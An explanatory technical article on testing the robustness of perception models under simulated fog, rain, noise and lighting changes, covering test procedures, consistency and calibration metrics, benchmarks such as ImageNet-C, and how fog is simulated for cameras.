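# Robustness testing of AI components with noise and environmental perturbations

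## What a perturbation test is

A perturbation test measures whether a trained model still gives correct and consistent outputs when a tester alters its inputs in a controlled way. The alterations imitate conditions the model will encounter in use, such as fog, rain, darkness, a blurred lens or electrical noise. Engineers run these tests on perception models, which turn camera images or lidar scans (distances measured with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, and on signal models, which interpret sound, radio or medical recordings.

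The model receives each of these inputs as an array of numbers. A colour photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high becomes 1.8 million numbers, three per pixel. An object detector takes in that array and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. A model that reads electrocardiograms takes in a series of voltages and might output the name of a heart rhythm.

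The component under test is the trained model with its fixed pre- and post-processing, such as resizing the image beforehand and discarding boxes whose confidence falls below a cut-off. The tester checks the component's outputs apart from the system that uses them. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested person detectors for search-and-rescue drones. It chose each detector's cut-off once, on clean images, and kept it for all the degraded ones, because a crew in the field commits to one setting before the mission. Retuning the cut-off for every condition would have measured best-case performance that no crew gets in the field.

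### Why a good score on clean data is not enough

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match human annotations on a large set of examples. It does not guarantee that the model will give the same output for two pictures that look like the same street to a person. Fog, for example, reduces the contrast between a dark coat and the road behind it. A person sees a hazier street, but nearly every pixel value has changed, possibly to a combination that was rare or absent in the training data. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) shows eight altered photographs of cars that people recognise easily. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, misclassified three of them.

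The contents of the training data make a large difference to test results. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compared drone detectors trained only on clear images with others also trained on foggy ones. It reports that the clear-only detectors had the lowest average scores in fog, and that their scores varied most with fog density.

The ranking of models can change too. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests three vehicle detectors on road photographs and on copies edited to add fog, darkness, rain and snow. It scores each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed vehicles and false alarms, and requires a score of at least 0.65. The middle column below gives the scores at half-strength fog with the strongest darkening.

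| Detector | F1, clean images | F1, fog and low light | Settings passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

The detector with the best clean score is the only one that fails at this setting, though it fails narrowly. Over all the settings it passes far more often than the others, so the clean score is informative, but an engineer cannot tell from it in which weather the detector will fall short.

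Such failures are easy to overlook in use because a frame with no detection boxes looks the same to the operator whether the ground is empty or the detector has missed everyone on it. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani cut the light in their drone images to about a twentieth, all three of their detectors found nobody. On 300 real night images, 2 of 759 people were detected.

### Why engineers simulate the conditions

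The alternative is to record real bad weather. *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, from the documentation of the image-perturbation toolkit NRTK, calls diverse real-world data the gold standard but says that collecting it exhaustively is prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible.

Real recordings made in different weather also differ in other ways, which makes the effect of the weather hard to isolate. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear daytime scenes from one dataset and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another. The YOLO11m detector's score for finding people fell by 10% in fog, 24% in rain and 35% at night, relative to its score on clear scenes. Its score for finding buses, however, rose in fog, from 0.62 to 0.69. Fog does not make buses easier to find,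 but the foggy set contained only 23 buses, on different roads from the clear set, so a few easy cases could have produced the gain. Some of the 10% loss for people may also come from the change of dataset.

Editing one set of photographs isolates the effect of fog, because the street, the people and the annotations stay the same while the fog thickens. It also lets engineers test many combinations of conditions. Li and colleagues combined nine strengths each of fog, low light and rain into 729 settings, which would never all occur naturally on one stretch of road. However, simulated fog only approximates real fog, and NRTK's developers advise engineers to present results as signs of potential sensitivity rather than proof of failure in operation.

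### What "robust" means

The ISO/IEC technical report *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (TR 24029-1, 2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No camera component could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because in thick enough fog a pedestrian no longer appears in the image. The report warns against vague goals. A requirement that a network be robust to inputs unlike its training data cannot be tested as stated, because the same network could comply fully or not at all depending on which inputs the tester picks.

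In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make the definition of robustness more precise by asking anyone who uses the word to specify what is robust and what it is robust to. In a perturbation test, this means that a component is robust to a named perturbation, over a stated range of strengths, if a stated measure of its performance stays above a stated level. Changing any of these can change the verdict, so calling a model robust without specifying them is not very informative.

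A perturbation test can check for either of two properties, which Hu and colleagues call correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation. Correctness-preservation requires that accuracy against the true answer does not fall under perturbation. Prediction-preservation requires that the output on the perturbed input matches the output on the nominal input, which is the recorded input before the tester perturbs it. A detector that misses the same pedestrian in clear air and in fog has preserved its prediction but is wrong both times. Prediction-preservation is a simple case of a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or not change, when the tester alters the input in a known way.

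### The procedure

In an invented example, a car maker is buying a camera-based pedestrian detector and specifies that it must work by day and at dusk, in moderate rain, and in fog with at least 100 m visibility. A test of this detector would go as follows.

1. State the operating domain: the conditions, such as visibility, light and rainfall, in which the system is meant to work. Here it is the car maker's specification. Full night lies outside it, so a miss at midnight does not breach the requirement, though the maker may well want to know about it. Test results can also redraw the boundary, a use that *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) proposes for tests under intensified conditions.

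2. Choose the perturbations. A perturbation is a controlled change to an input that imitates noise, weather, lighting or a sensor fault. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), which presents a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, offers 38 fixed ones, including noise, blur, weather and distortion. For signal models, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft third part of the same series, suggests power-line noise on electrocardiograms and background noise on speech. The pedestrian detector needs fog, rain and dimming at least, and probably the grainy sensor noise that comes with dusk. Testers usually apply each at several severity levels, numbered settings of its strength, often 1 to 5.

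3. Set the tolerated range and the acceptance threshold. The tolerated range is the span of perturbation strength within which the component must meet its requirement; for fog it runs from clear air to 100 m visibility. The acceptance threshold is the lowest performance, or the largest loss, that counts as a pass within that range: say, 90 of every 100 annotated pedestrians found. Both belong before the test, since a tester who has seen the results can always find a threshold that fits them.

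4. Generate the perturbed inputs from the nominal ones. The annotations carry over, because added fog hides a pedestrian without moving her. This holds only while the altered picture still shows the scene, and the developers of *PerturbationDrive* inspected each of their perturbations by hand for that reason. In a combined test the tester must also pick a configuration, one choice of severity level for every perturbation. *TestifAI* (2026) writes it as a list: with fog, rain and dimming in that order, (0, 4, 2) means no fog, rain at level 4 and dimming at level 2. Combined tests exist because of interactions, effects of combined perturbations that the tester cannot predict from their separate effects.

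5. Run the component on the nominal and the perturbed inputs, with identical settings.

6. Compare the outputs with the annotations, with the nominal outputs, or with both, depending on the requirement. *TestifAI* scores each configuration by the fraction of inputs on which the model remains correct.

7. Report the result for each perturbation and level, and not only the average. If the detector scores 0.95 in nine configurations and 0.40 in the tenth, the average is still close to 0.90, and the tenth may be wet dusk in November.

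If the component misses a target, the engineers return to whichever step was at fault, which may be the goal, the test plan or the model. This whole process uses recorded inputs, which the detector's outputs don't affect. In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs control the system and so change the component's next inputs. For example, if the detector recognizes a pedestrian late, the car brakes late, and the next image shows the pedestrian closer. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore reports its model-level and system-level results separately.

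### Natural and adversarial perturbations

Natural perturbations, such as fog, rain and sensor noise, arise without anyone intending harm. The tester samples them by drawing noise at random or stepping through severity levels. An adversarial perturbation comes from an opponent who searches all changes of a permitted size for the one that causes the worst result. The permitted size is usually so small that a person would hardly notice the change.

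*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) distinguishes robustness to natural perturbations from adversarial robustness using the error set, which is the set of all inputs a classifier gets wrong. Robustness to a natural perturbation is the probability that a randomly perturbed input falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that no input within a small distance ε of a clean input is in the error set, so it depends only on how close the nearest error is, not on how common errors are among the perturbed inputs.

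A component can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and Ford and colleagues' arithmetic shows why. Take a small image of 3,072 numbers and add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each. The noisy image typically lies at a distance of σ√3072, about 5.5, from the original. Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers errs on only 1% of such images. The nearest error is then at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), about 0.23, from the original, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An opponent therefore needs a change less than a twentieth the size of the noise that the classifier handles correctly 99% of the time. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, almost none of which lead towards the boundary, while the opponent puts the whole change into the one that does. Real neural networks have curved boundaries,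 but those that Ford and colleagues measured came close to this prediction. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a matching result that adding random perturbations during training improves robustness to such perturbations but leaves worst-case robustness near zero.

Passing an adversarial test does not show that a model can handle fog either. The test covers only small changes to each image, and weather changes the image far more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about natural variation in general. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) adds that adversarial changes are typically meaningless local noise, whereas fog and blur impose a pattern on the whole picture. Ford and colleagues tested a model trained on adversarial examples. Under the most severe loss of contrast, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary model.

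Researchers still disagree about how closely robustness to attack and robustness to corruption are related. Ford and colleagues regard the two weaknesses as symptoms of one problem, and their adversarially trained model improved on average over 15 kinds of image corruption. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also found gains for noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each taken as a group, when training limited the overall size of the change to the image. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found large losses when training instead limited the change to any single pixel value. But in all three studies performance got worse on fog and contrast, the conditions a pedestrian detector most needs to handle. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared 61 object detectors and found no correlation between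 the two kinds of robustness, though the detectors' worst-case corruption scores were so low that the comparison is weak evidence.

If a detector fails under ordinary rain or noise, an attacker who can produce the same change doesn't need to search for a cleverer one, so the failure also counts against the component's security. If the detector passes, the car maker would still need a separate adversarial test to find out whether it withstands deliberate attacks.

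## What it means for an output to stay consistent

A tester can check whether an output stays correct (correctness-preservation), whether it stays the same (prediction-preservation), and whether its confidence stays accurate. A component can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the invented example below, two classifiers read four traffic signs, first in clear air and then in fog.

| True sign | Model A, clear | Model A, fog | Model B, clear | Model B, fog |
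|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Yield |
| Yield | Yield | Yield | Yield | Yield |
| Speed limit | Stop | Stop | Stop | Speed limit |
| No entry | Stop | Stop | No entry | No entry |

Model A gives the same four answers in both conditions, so it satisfies prediction-preservation, but half of those answers are wrong. Model B scores 75% in both conditions, so it satisfies correctness-preservation, although two of its four answers changed. If both models attach a confidence of 0.75 to every answer, Model B's confidence matches its accuracy in fog, while Model A's is 25 percentage points too high.

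Real models can behave like Model B. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about images, then repeated the questions after shifting each image slightly. Of 27,944 answers on shifted images, 694 had changed from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, but about 6% of the answers changed, some from one wrong option to another.

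The change in accuracy is the difference between those two counts, so it can be near zero even when many answers change. Accuracy still limits how many can change. If every input has one right answer, an answer can change only where the model is wrong before or after the perturbation, so the share of changed answers cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. A classifier with 1% errors in clear air and 2% in fog changes at most 3% of its answers. The two requirements are therefore nearly the same for a component that accurate, but they can differ widely for one with 62% accuracy.

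The share of changed answers also depends on what the tester counts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 variants of each image by shifting, cropping, scaling, rotating or writing on it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 7% of its answers, but 36% of the images had at least one changed answer. Two larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did no better on sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. They changed 8% and 7% of their answers, and 19% and 17% of the 560 images had at least one changed answer. The share of images affected can only grow as the tester tries more variants, so it means little without the number tried.

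Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were more often right on the images where their answers never changed. Engineers can therefore use instability to find doubtful answers without annotations. But instability is a poor target for repair, because restoring a model's original answer restores an error if that answer was wrong. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes a method with this limitation, which aims to recover the original answer after blur or a change of exposure has altered it.

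### Metamorphic relations

Prediction-preservation is cheap to test because the nominal output serves as the expected answer, so nobody has to annotate the image. Metamorphic relations extend this to outputs that ought to change. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies them to self-driving software, writes the general form as

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))

where p is the program, i an input, f_I a change to the input and f_O the matching change to the output. Its example is the sine function. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x), a programmer can run the code on 0.3 and on −0.3 and check that the results differ only in sign, without knowing the sine of either number.

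When mild sensor noise is added to an image of a pedestrian, f_O leaves the output unchanged, so the detector should return the same box. When a road image is mirrored, f_O reverses the sign of the steering angle. A model that output 8° to the left should now output 8° to the right, and it fails if it repeats its first answer. Mirroring also moves detection boxes to known positions. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a box that spans columns 200 to 240 should move to columns 760 to 800.

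Satisfying a relation is, by itself, weak evidence that a model is correct. A steering model that always outputs 0° passes both the noise test and the mirror test, since −0 equals 0. Engineers still need some annotated inputs to check that the nominal outputs are right.

### When the perturbation removes the answer

Suppose a tester thickens the fog until nothing of a distant pedestrian remains in the pixels. "No detection" is now the right output for a camera component, but it counts as a failure whether it is compared with the nominal output or with the annotation. A detector that still draws a box there would score better, although it can only be guessing, perhaps from the zebra crossing. The tester has to drop such images or re-annotate them as "not visible" before the test. Hu and colleagues set this boundary according to what people can still recognise.

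Whether a label stays correct after a perturbation can also depend on the question. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that tilting a picture may change the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" but not to "Is there an elephant in the room?"

Benchmarks do not always make this distinction. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models on altered images but kept the original answer key. Mirroring the images lowered accuracy on MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, by an average of 6.9 percentage points across nine models. Turning the images upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours by 10.1. The researchers interpret the drop on upside-down images as a sign that models depend on the usual orientation of images. But the original key is wrong for any question about left and right in a mirrored picture, or about colour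 in an inverted one, so part of these losses may come from the answer key.

### DeepTest's tolerance for steering

Steering angles raise a further difficulty, because a car can follow the same bend safely at slightly different angles. A relation that demands identical outputs would flag many harmless differences. *DeepTest* (2017), an early study of automated testing for neural networks that steer cars, replaced equality with a tolerance:

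(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human-labelled angle for image i, θₜᵢ is the model's angle for the altered image, MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a multiplier that the tester picks. The rule compares the model's output with the human label, so it checks whether the output is correct within a margin rather than whether it stayed the same, although the study calls it a metamorphic relation.

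The choice of λ decides most of the result. Across three models from a public driving competition, the study counted these violations:

| λ | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

At λ = 5, a single model called Rambo produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations, which the total conceals.

The rule also allows larger errors from less accurate models. The study scales steering so that 1 stands for 25°. If its squared errors use the same scale, λ = 5 allows an error of 12.5° for Rambo, whose mean squared error is 0.05, and almost 18° for Epoch, whose mean squared error is 0.10. A fixed limit in degrees, based on how much steering error the car can tolerate, would avoid this.

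Some alterations, such as a 30° rotation, change the correct steering angle itself. To exclude them, *DeepTest* dropped any setting of a simple alteration that changed the model's mean squared error by more than a fixed amount. This filter catches large rotations, but it would also discard a blur that the model handles badly on every image, which is a failure the tester wants to find. *DeepTest* did not apply the filter to fog and rain. Of the 6,339 violations reported at the chosen thresholds, 130 were judged to be false alarms when checked by hand.

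### Measures for each kind of output

Most tasks have one set of measures for correctness and another for sameness.

| Output | Against the annotation | Against the nominal output |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | Accuracy | Share of labels that agree |
| Detection boxes | Share of annotated objects found; false alarms | Share of nominal boxes retained; new boxes |
| Continuous value, such as an angle or a depth | Mean squared error; largest error | Mean squared change; largest change |
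| Embedding | No direct measure | Distance between the two vectors |

Detection needs a rule for deciding when two boxes show the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box 40 pixels wide moves sideways by 4 pixels, the intersection over union is 36/44, or 0.82. If a distant pedestrian's box is 10 pixels wide, the same shift gives 6/14, or 0.43, which is below the common cut-off of 0.5. A single cut-off is therefore stricter for distant people than for near ones.

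A report of how many detections a detector retains should also include how many new boxes it adds. Suppose a detector outputs eight boxes in clear air and seven in rain, and six of the boxes in rain match boxes from clear air. The detector has retained 75% of its detections and added one box. Only the annotations can show whether the new box contains a person or a reflection.

For continuous outputs, an average can hide a short, large error. A steering model that runs for 1,000 frames, or 50 seconds at 20 frames per second, might be off by 0.5° on 990 frames and by 15° on the other ten. Its mean squared error is (990 × 0.25 + 10 × 225)/1,000, or about 2.5, roughly the same as for a model that is always off by 1.6°. If the ten bad frames are consecutive, the first model steers 15° wrong for half a second, and how much harm that does depends on the rest of the car. The largest deviation distinguishes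 the two models, but a single bad annotation can determine it, so it helps to also report the longest run of frames above a limit.

### Distance between embeddings

Some components do not output a label. A vision foundation model, for example, is a general-purpose network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models use for tasks such as classification and depth estimation. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far nine kinds of perturbation move the embeddings of six such models, four from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINO v2.

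They scaled every embedding to length 1, so that each is a point on a sphere, and compared three measures over all the altered versions of an image. The first is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the smallest cosine similarity between any two versions. The second is half the largest straight-line distance between any two versions, which equals the square root of the first and so ranks models identically. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions. If three embeddings point in directions 120° apart, they are spread as evenly as three points on a circle can be. DivergenceRadius is then 1, its maximum, but the cosine measure is only 0.75.

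The nine perturbations also reduce accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy over five settings of each perturbation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Perturbation | CLIP, no extra training (%) | DINO v2 with trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 |
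| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 63.5 | 85.0 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 |

DINO v2 loses less throughout, but it is also larger and its classifier was trained on labelled images, so the table does not show which difference is responsible. When Liu and colleagues compared models of equal size from the two families, neither family was consistently steadier. The average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for CLIP, while under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger CLIP models were generally less steady than smaller ones, while larger DINO v2 models were generally steadier.

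Embedding distance predicted lost accuracy fairly well across the nine perturbations, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 depending on the dataset, classifier and measure. An engineer without annotations could therefore use it to find the perturbations most likely to reduce accuracy. However, it can't show that a particular output has become wrong, and some movement is legitimate. An embedding that carries information about the weather should move when fog appears.

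Wani and colleagues argue that embeddings can also move far even when the answer stays the same. Writing an instruction such as "Answer is X" across the image lowered the average cosine similarity to 0.866, compared with 0.989 for small shifts, although about 81% of the answers stayed the same. Those averages include both changed and unchanged answers, so they only suggest how far the embedding moves when the answer does not change.

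### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Researchers usually want a single score to compare many models over many perturbations. The most influential one comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 perturbations, called corruptions, to ImageNet's validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather or lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, giving 75 altered versions of the dataset. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions because it is meant to test how models cope with unfamiliar conditions.

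Fog causes more errors than a change of brightness for nearly any model. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s,c) is the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

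ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier than AlexNet, gets about 54% of images wrong in fog, averaged over the five levels. AlexNet gets 81.9% wrong, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 54/81.9, or 66. Under JPEG compression the error rates are about 47% and 60.7%, which gives 77. ResNet-50 thus scores worse on JPEG compression than on fog, even though it makes fewer mistakes on the JPEG images. The score also omits how often the classifier fails in fog, which is what a buyer of a camera component most needs to know. Similarly, ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to an average error rate of about 61%, but a reader can't calculate that rate from the score alone.

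Dividing by the reference model's error rate also compresses the scale for corruptions where that error rate is very high. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise (random coloured specks), so a model that failed on every image would score just 108, compared with 177 under changes of brightness.

A low mCE can also reflect good clean accuracy more than resistance to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error rises 23 points, from 23.9% to about 47%, and AlexNet's rises 17 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%, which gives a relative score of about 132. The average over all 15 corruptions is 105, so by this measure ResNet-50 degrades slightly more than AlexNet, despite its much better mCE.

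Scores computed with different reference models can't be compared. Saxena and colleagues used one reference model for MMBench and another for MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, exam-style questions. Lower scores are better, and InternVL3.5-14B scores 92.0 on MMBench and 85.0 on MMMU-Pro, even though its clean accuracy is 86.6% on MMBench and only 42.0% on MMMU-Pro.

Summing over severity levels assumes that a higher level is harder for the model, but Saxena and colleagues found exceptions. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered their models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points at its lowest setting and by less at higher ones. The strongest darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points. The worst settings, mostly enlargement and warping of the image, lowered individual models' scores by between 26 and 34 points, while average losses were small.

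Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a companion to their correctness benchmark ImageNet-C, to measure whether a model's output stays the same under small changes to an image. Each of its sequences has more than 30 frames, and for most perturbations every frame differs slightly from the one before. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the model's top label changes. As an object slowly changed in size, ResNet-18 had a 15.6% chance of switching labels from one frame to the next. Comparing neighbouring frames detects frequent label changes but can miss a lasting failure. A model that switches to a wrong label halfway through a sequence and keeps it has a flip probability of about 3%, though half its outputs no longer match the nominal one.

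### Confidence under perturbation

Systems often act on confidence, for example by ignoring weak detections or handing doubtful cases to a person. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that a model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

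ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If 100 predictions all carry a confidence of 0.9 and 60 are right, the error is 0.3.

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and calibration on small images of traffic signs. In the heaviest simulated rain, a classifier trained only on clean images was right 57.9% of the time, with a calibration error above 30%. Training on realistic generated rain lowered the error to about 20% in the best-calibrated models, which is still large for a system that uses confidence to decide when to slow down.

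Perturbation sometimes lowers the calibration error. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six families of classifier on an extended ImageNet-C. The older ones became more overconfident with each increase in severity. Three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error fell as the corruption grew. The error fell because their accuracy dropped towards their already low confidence, not because the models handled the corruption better. The formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so testers should also report whether it is too high or too low.

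Correcting a model's confidence on clean images can worsen its calibration on perturbed ones. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on clean images. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's error by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, compared with the uncorrected model. Such a correction is part of the component's fixed post-processing, so the tester should leave it on and measure calibration at every severity level.

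Vision-language models have an internal probability for each answer and can also write a confidence in words. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two in two small models on degraded images and found that the internal probability contained information about errors that the written confidence lacked. Temperature scaling did not fix this, since it rescales confidence without adding information about which answers are wrong. A test report should therefore specify which of the two it measures.

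Discarding low-confidence answers protects a system only if confidence falls when accuracy does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked this for 16 models that interpret satellite images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models stayed so confident that a confidence cut-off let nearly all their answers through.

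## How noise, weather and lighting are simulated for cameras and lidar

All of these measures depend on how realistic the altered images are. If simulated fog hides nearby pedestrians as much as distant ones, a detector can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with fog. Simulations vary widely in how closely they reproduce what happens in a camera, and their errors are easiest to find by tracing the light from the street to the image file.

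### From the street to the file

Light from the scene passes through the air and the lens to the sensor, where each pixel counts the photons that arrive during the exposure. A pixel usually sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the raw image has only one colour per pixel. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw image into a picture. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) lists the common steps: white balance, clipping at the black and white levels, denoising, demosaicing (estimating each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours), colour conversion, tone mapping and JPEG compression.

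| Stage | What can go wrong | Usual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Fog, rain, snow | Mix in grey light according to distance; draw streaks or flakes |
| Lens and exposure | Defocus, motion blur, drops, flare | Spread each point of light; warp patches; add light |
| Sensor | Noise, dead pixels, overexposure | Random draws for each pixel; clipping |
| Image processing | Wrong colour or contrast, smearing | Rescale or smooth pixel values |
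| Compression and transfer | Blocky patches, lost data | Re-encode at lower quality; delete parts |

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) classifies image faults by the stage that causes them, because faults that look alike can behave differently. Defocus, movement and heavy denoising all blur an image, but defocus depends on distance and aperture, motion blur depends on what moved during the exposure, and denoising often smooths the whole frame evenly. A detector that works under one kind of blur may therefore fail under another.

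The right arithmetic also depends on the stage, because raw sensor values are proportional to the light and the values in a finished picture are not. *PPISP* (2026), which models cameras for 3D reconstruction, treats exposure, darkening towards the corners and colour correction as linear, and only the final camera response as non-linear. A common approximation to that response stores 255 × L^(1/2.2), where L is the light as a fraction of the maximum. Half the maximum light is then stored as 186 rather than 128, and a tester who halves the stored values cuts the light to about 22% of its original level.

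The same mistake can distort simulated fog and blur, since both act on light. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) avoids it by applying its perturbations to raw sensor data. A tester who has only processed images can approximately reverse the camera's response curve before applying the perturbations.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the pedestrian's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Most simulators use Koschmieder's law:

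I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

For each pixel, J is the brightness in clear air, I is the brightness in fog and d is the distance in metres. The coefficient β sets how quickly the fog removes light, and t is the share of light that reaches the camera. A, called atmospheric light, is the brightness of the fog itself.

Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. Meteorologists call it fog only when visibility is below 1 km (Mohamed and Huang, 2026, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*), so β in fog is at least 0.003 per metre. The car maker's visibility limit of 100 m corresponds to β = 0.03 per metre. At that density, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps exp(−0.03 × 50), or about 22%, of the contrast.

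The table shows the formula applied to a dark coat with brightness 60 in front of a road surface with brightness 100, both at the same distance, in fog with brightness 200.

| Distance | Light that arrives | Coat | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 m | 74% | 96 | 126 | 30 |
| 25 m | 47% | 134 | 153 | 19 |
| 50 m | 22% | 169 | 178 | 9 |
| 100 m | 5% | 193 | 195 | 2 |

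A difference of two brightness levels is small enough for sensor noise or compression to hide.

The simulator needs a distance for every pixel to produce this pattern. A uniform haze overlay uses one value of t for the whole picture. If the tester picks 22%, which is right at 50 m, a pedestrian at 10 m keeps 22% of the contrast instead of 74%, and a building at 200 m keeps 22% instead of about 0.2%. The test is then too hard for near objects and too easy for distant ones, and its score does not correspond to any visibility in metres.

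Driving simulators provide the exact distance to everything in a scene. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) used one to generate 666 driving scenes, each in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. For real photographs, the tester has to estimate depth. Mohamed and Huang tried a model that fills the gaps between lidar points, but it placed the sky only 40 to 50 m away in a sample scene, so the sky would have stayed partly clear behind buildings that the fog had hidden. They chose Depth Pro, which estimates depth from the photograph alone. Its typical error within 120 m was larger (3.9 m against 1.9 m), but it placed the sky more than 2 km away, where any fog hides it completely. Its average relative error was about 15%, so a pedestrian at 50 m who should keep 22% of their contrast could keep between 18% and 28%.

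Simpler tools estimate distance from a pixel's position in the image. Albumentations, a library of image alterations, has a mode that treats the top of the image as far and the bottom as near. This suits an empty road but puts more fog on the roof of a nearby lorry than on its wheels. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) uses a similar gradient, from 0 m at the bottom edge to 160 m at the top. It also gives β as 0.0375 for a visibility of 100 m, where the formula gives 0.030. If its code uses 0.0375, the simulated visibility is about 80 m.

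Values of β are comparable only when the depths are in metres. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* uses β values from 0.4 to 3.6 without units and warns against comparing them with the 0.005 to 0.02 of a well-known metric dataset. Verbal labels aren't comparable between papers either. The "heavy" fog in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) has a visibility of 300 to 500 m, so it is thinner than the "light" fog of Panwar and colleagues. A test report should therefore give the visibility in metres.

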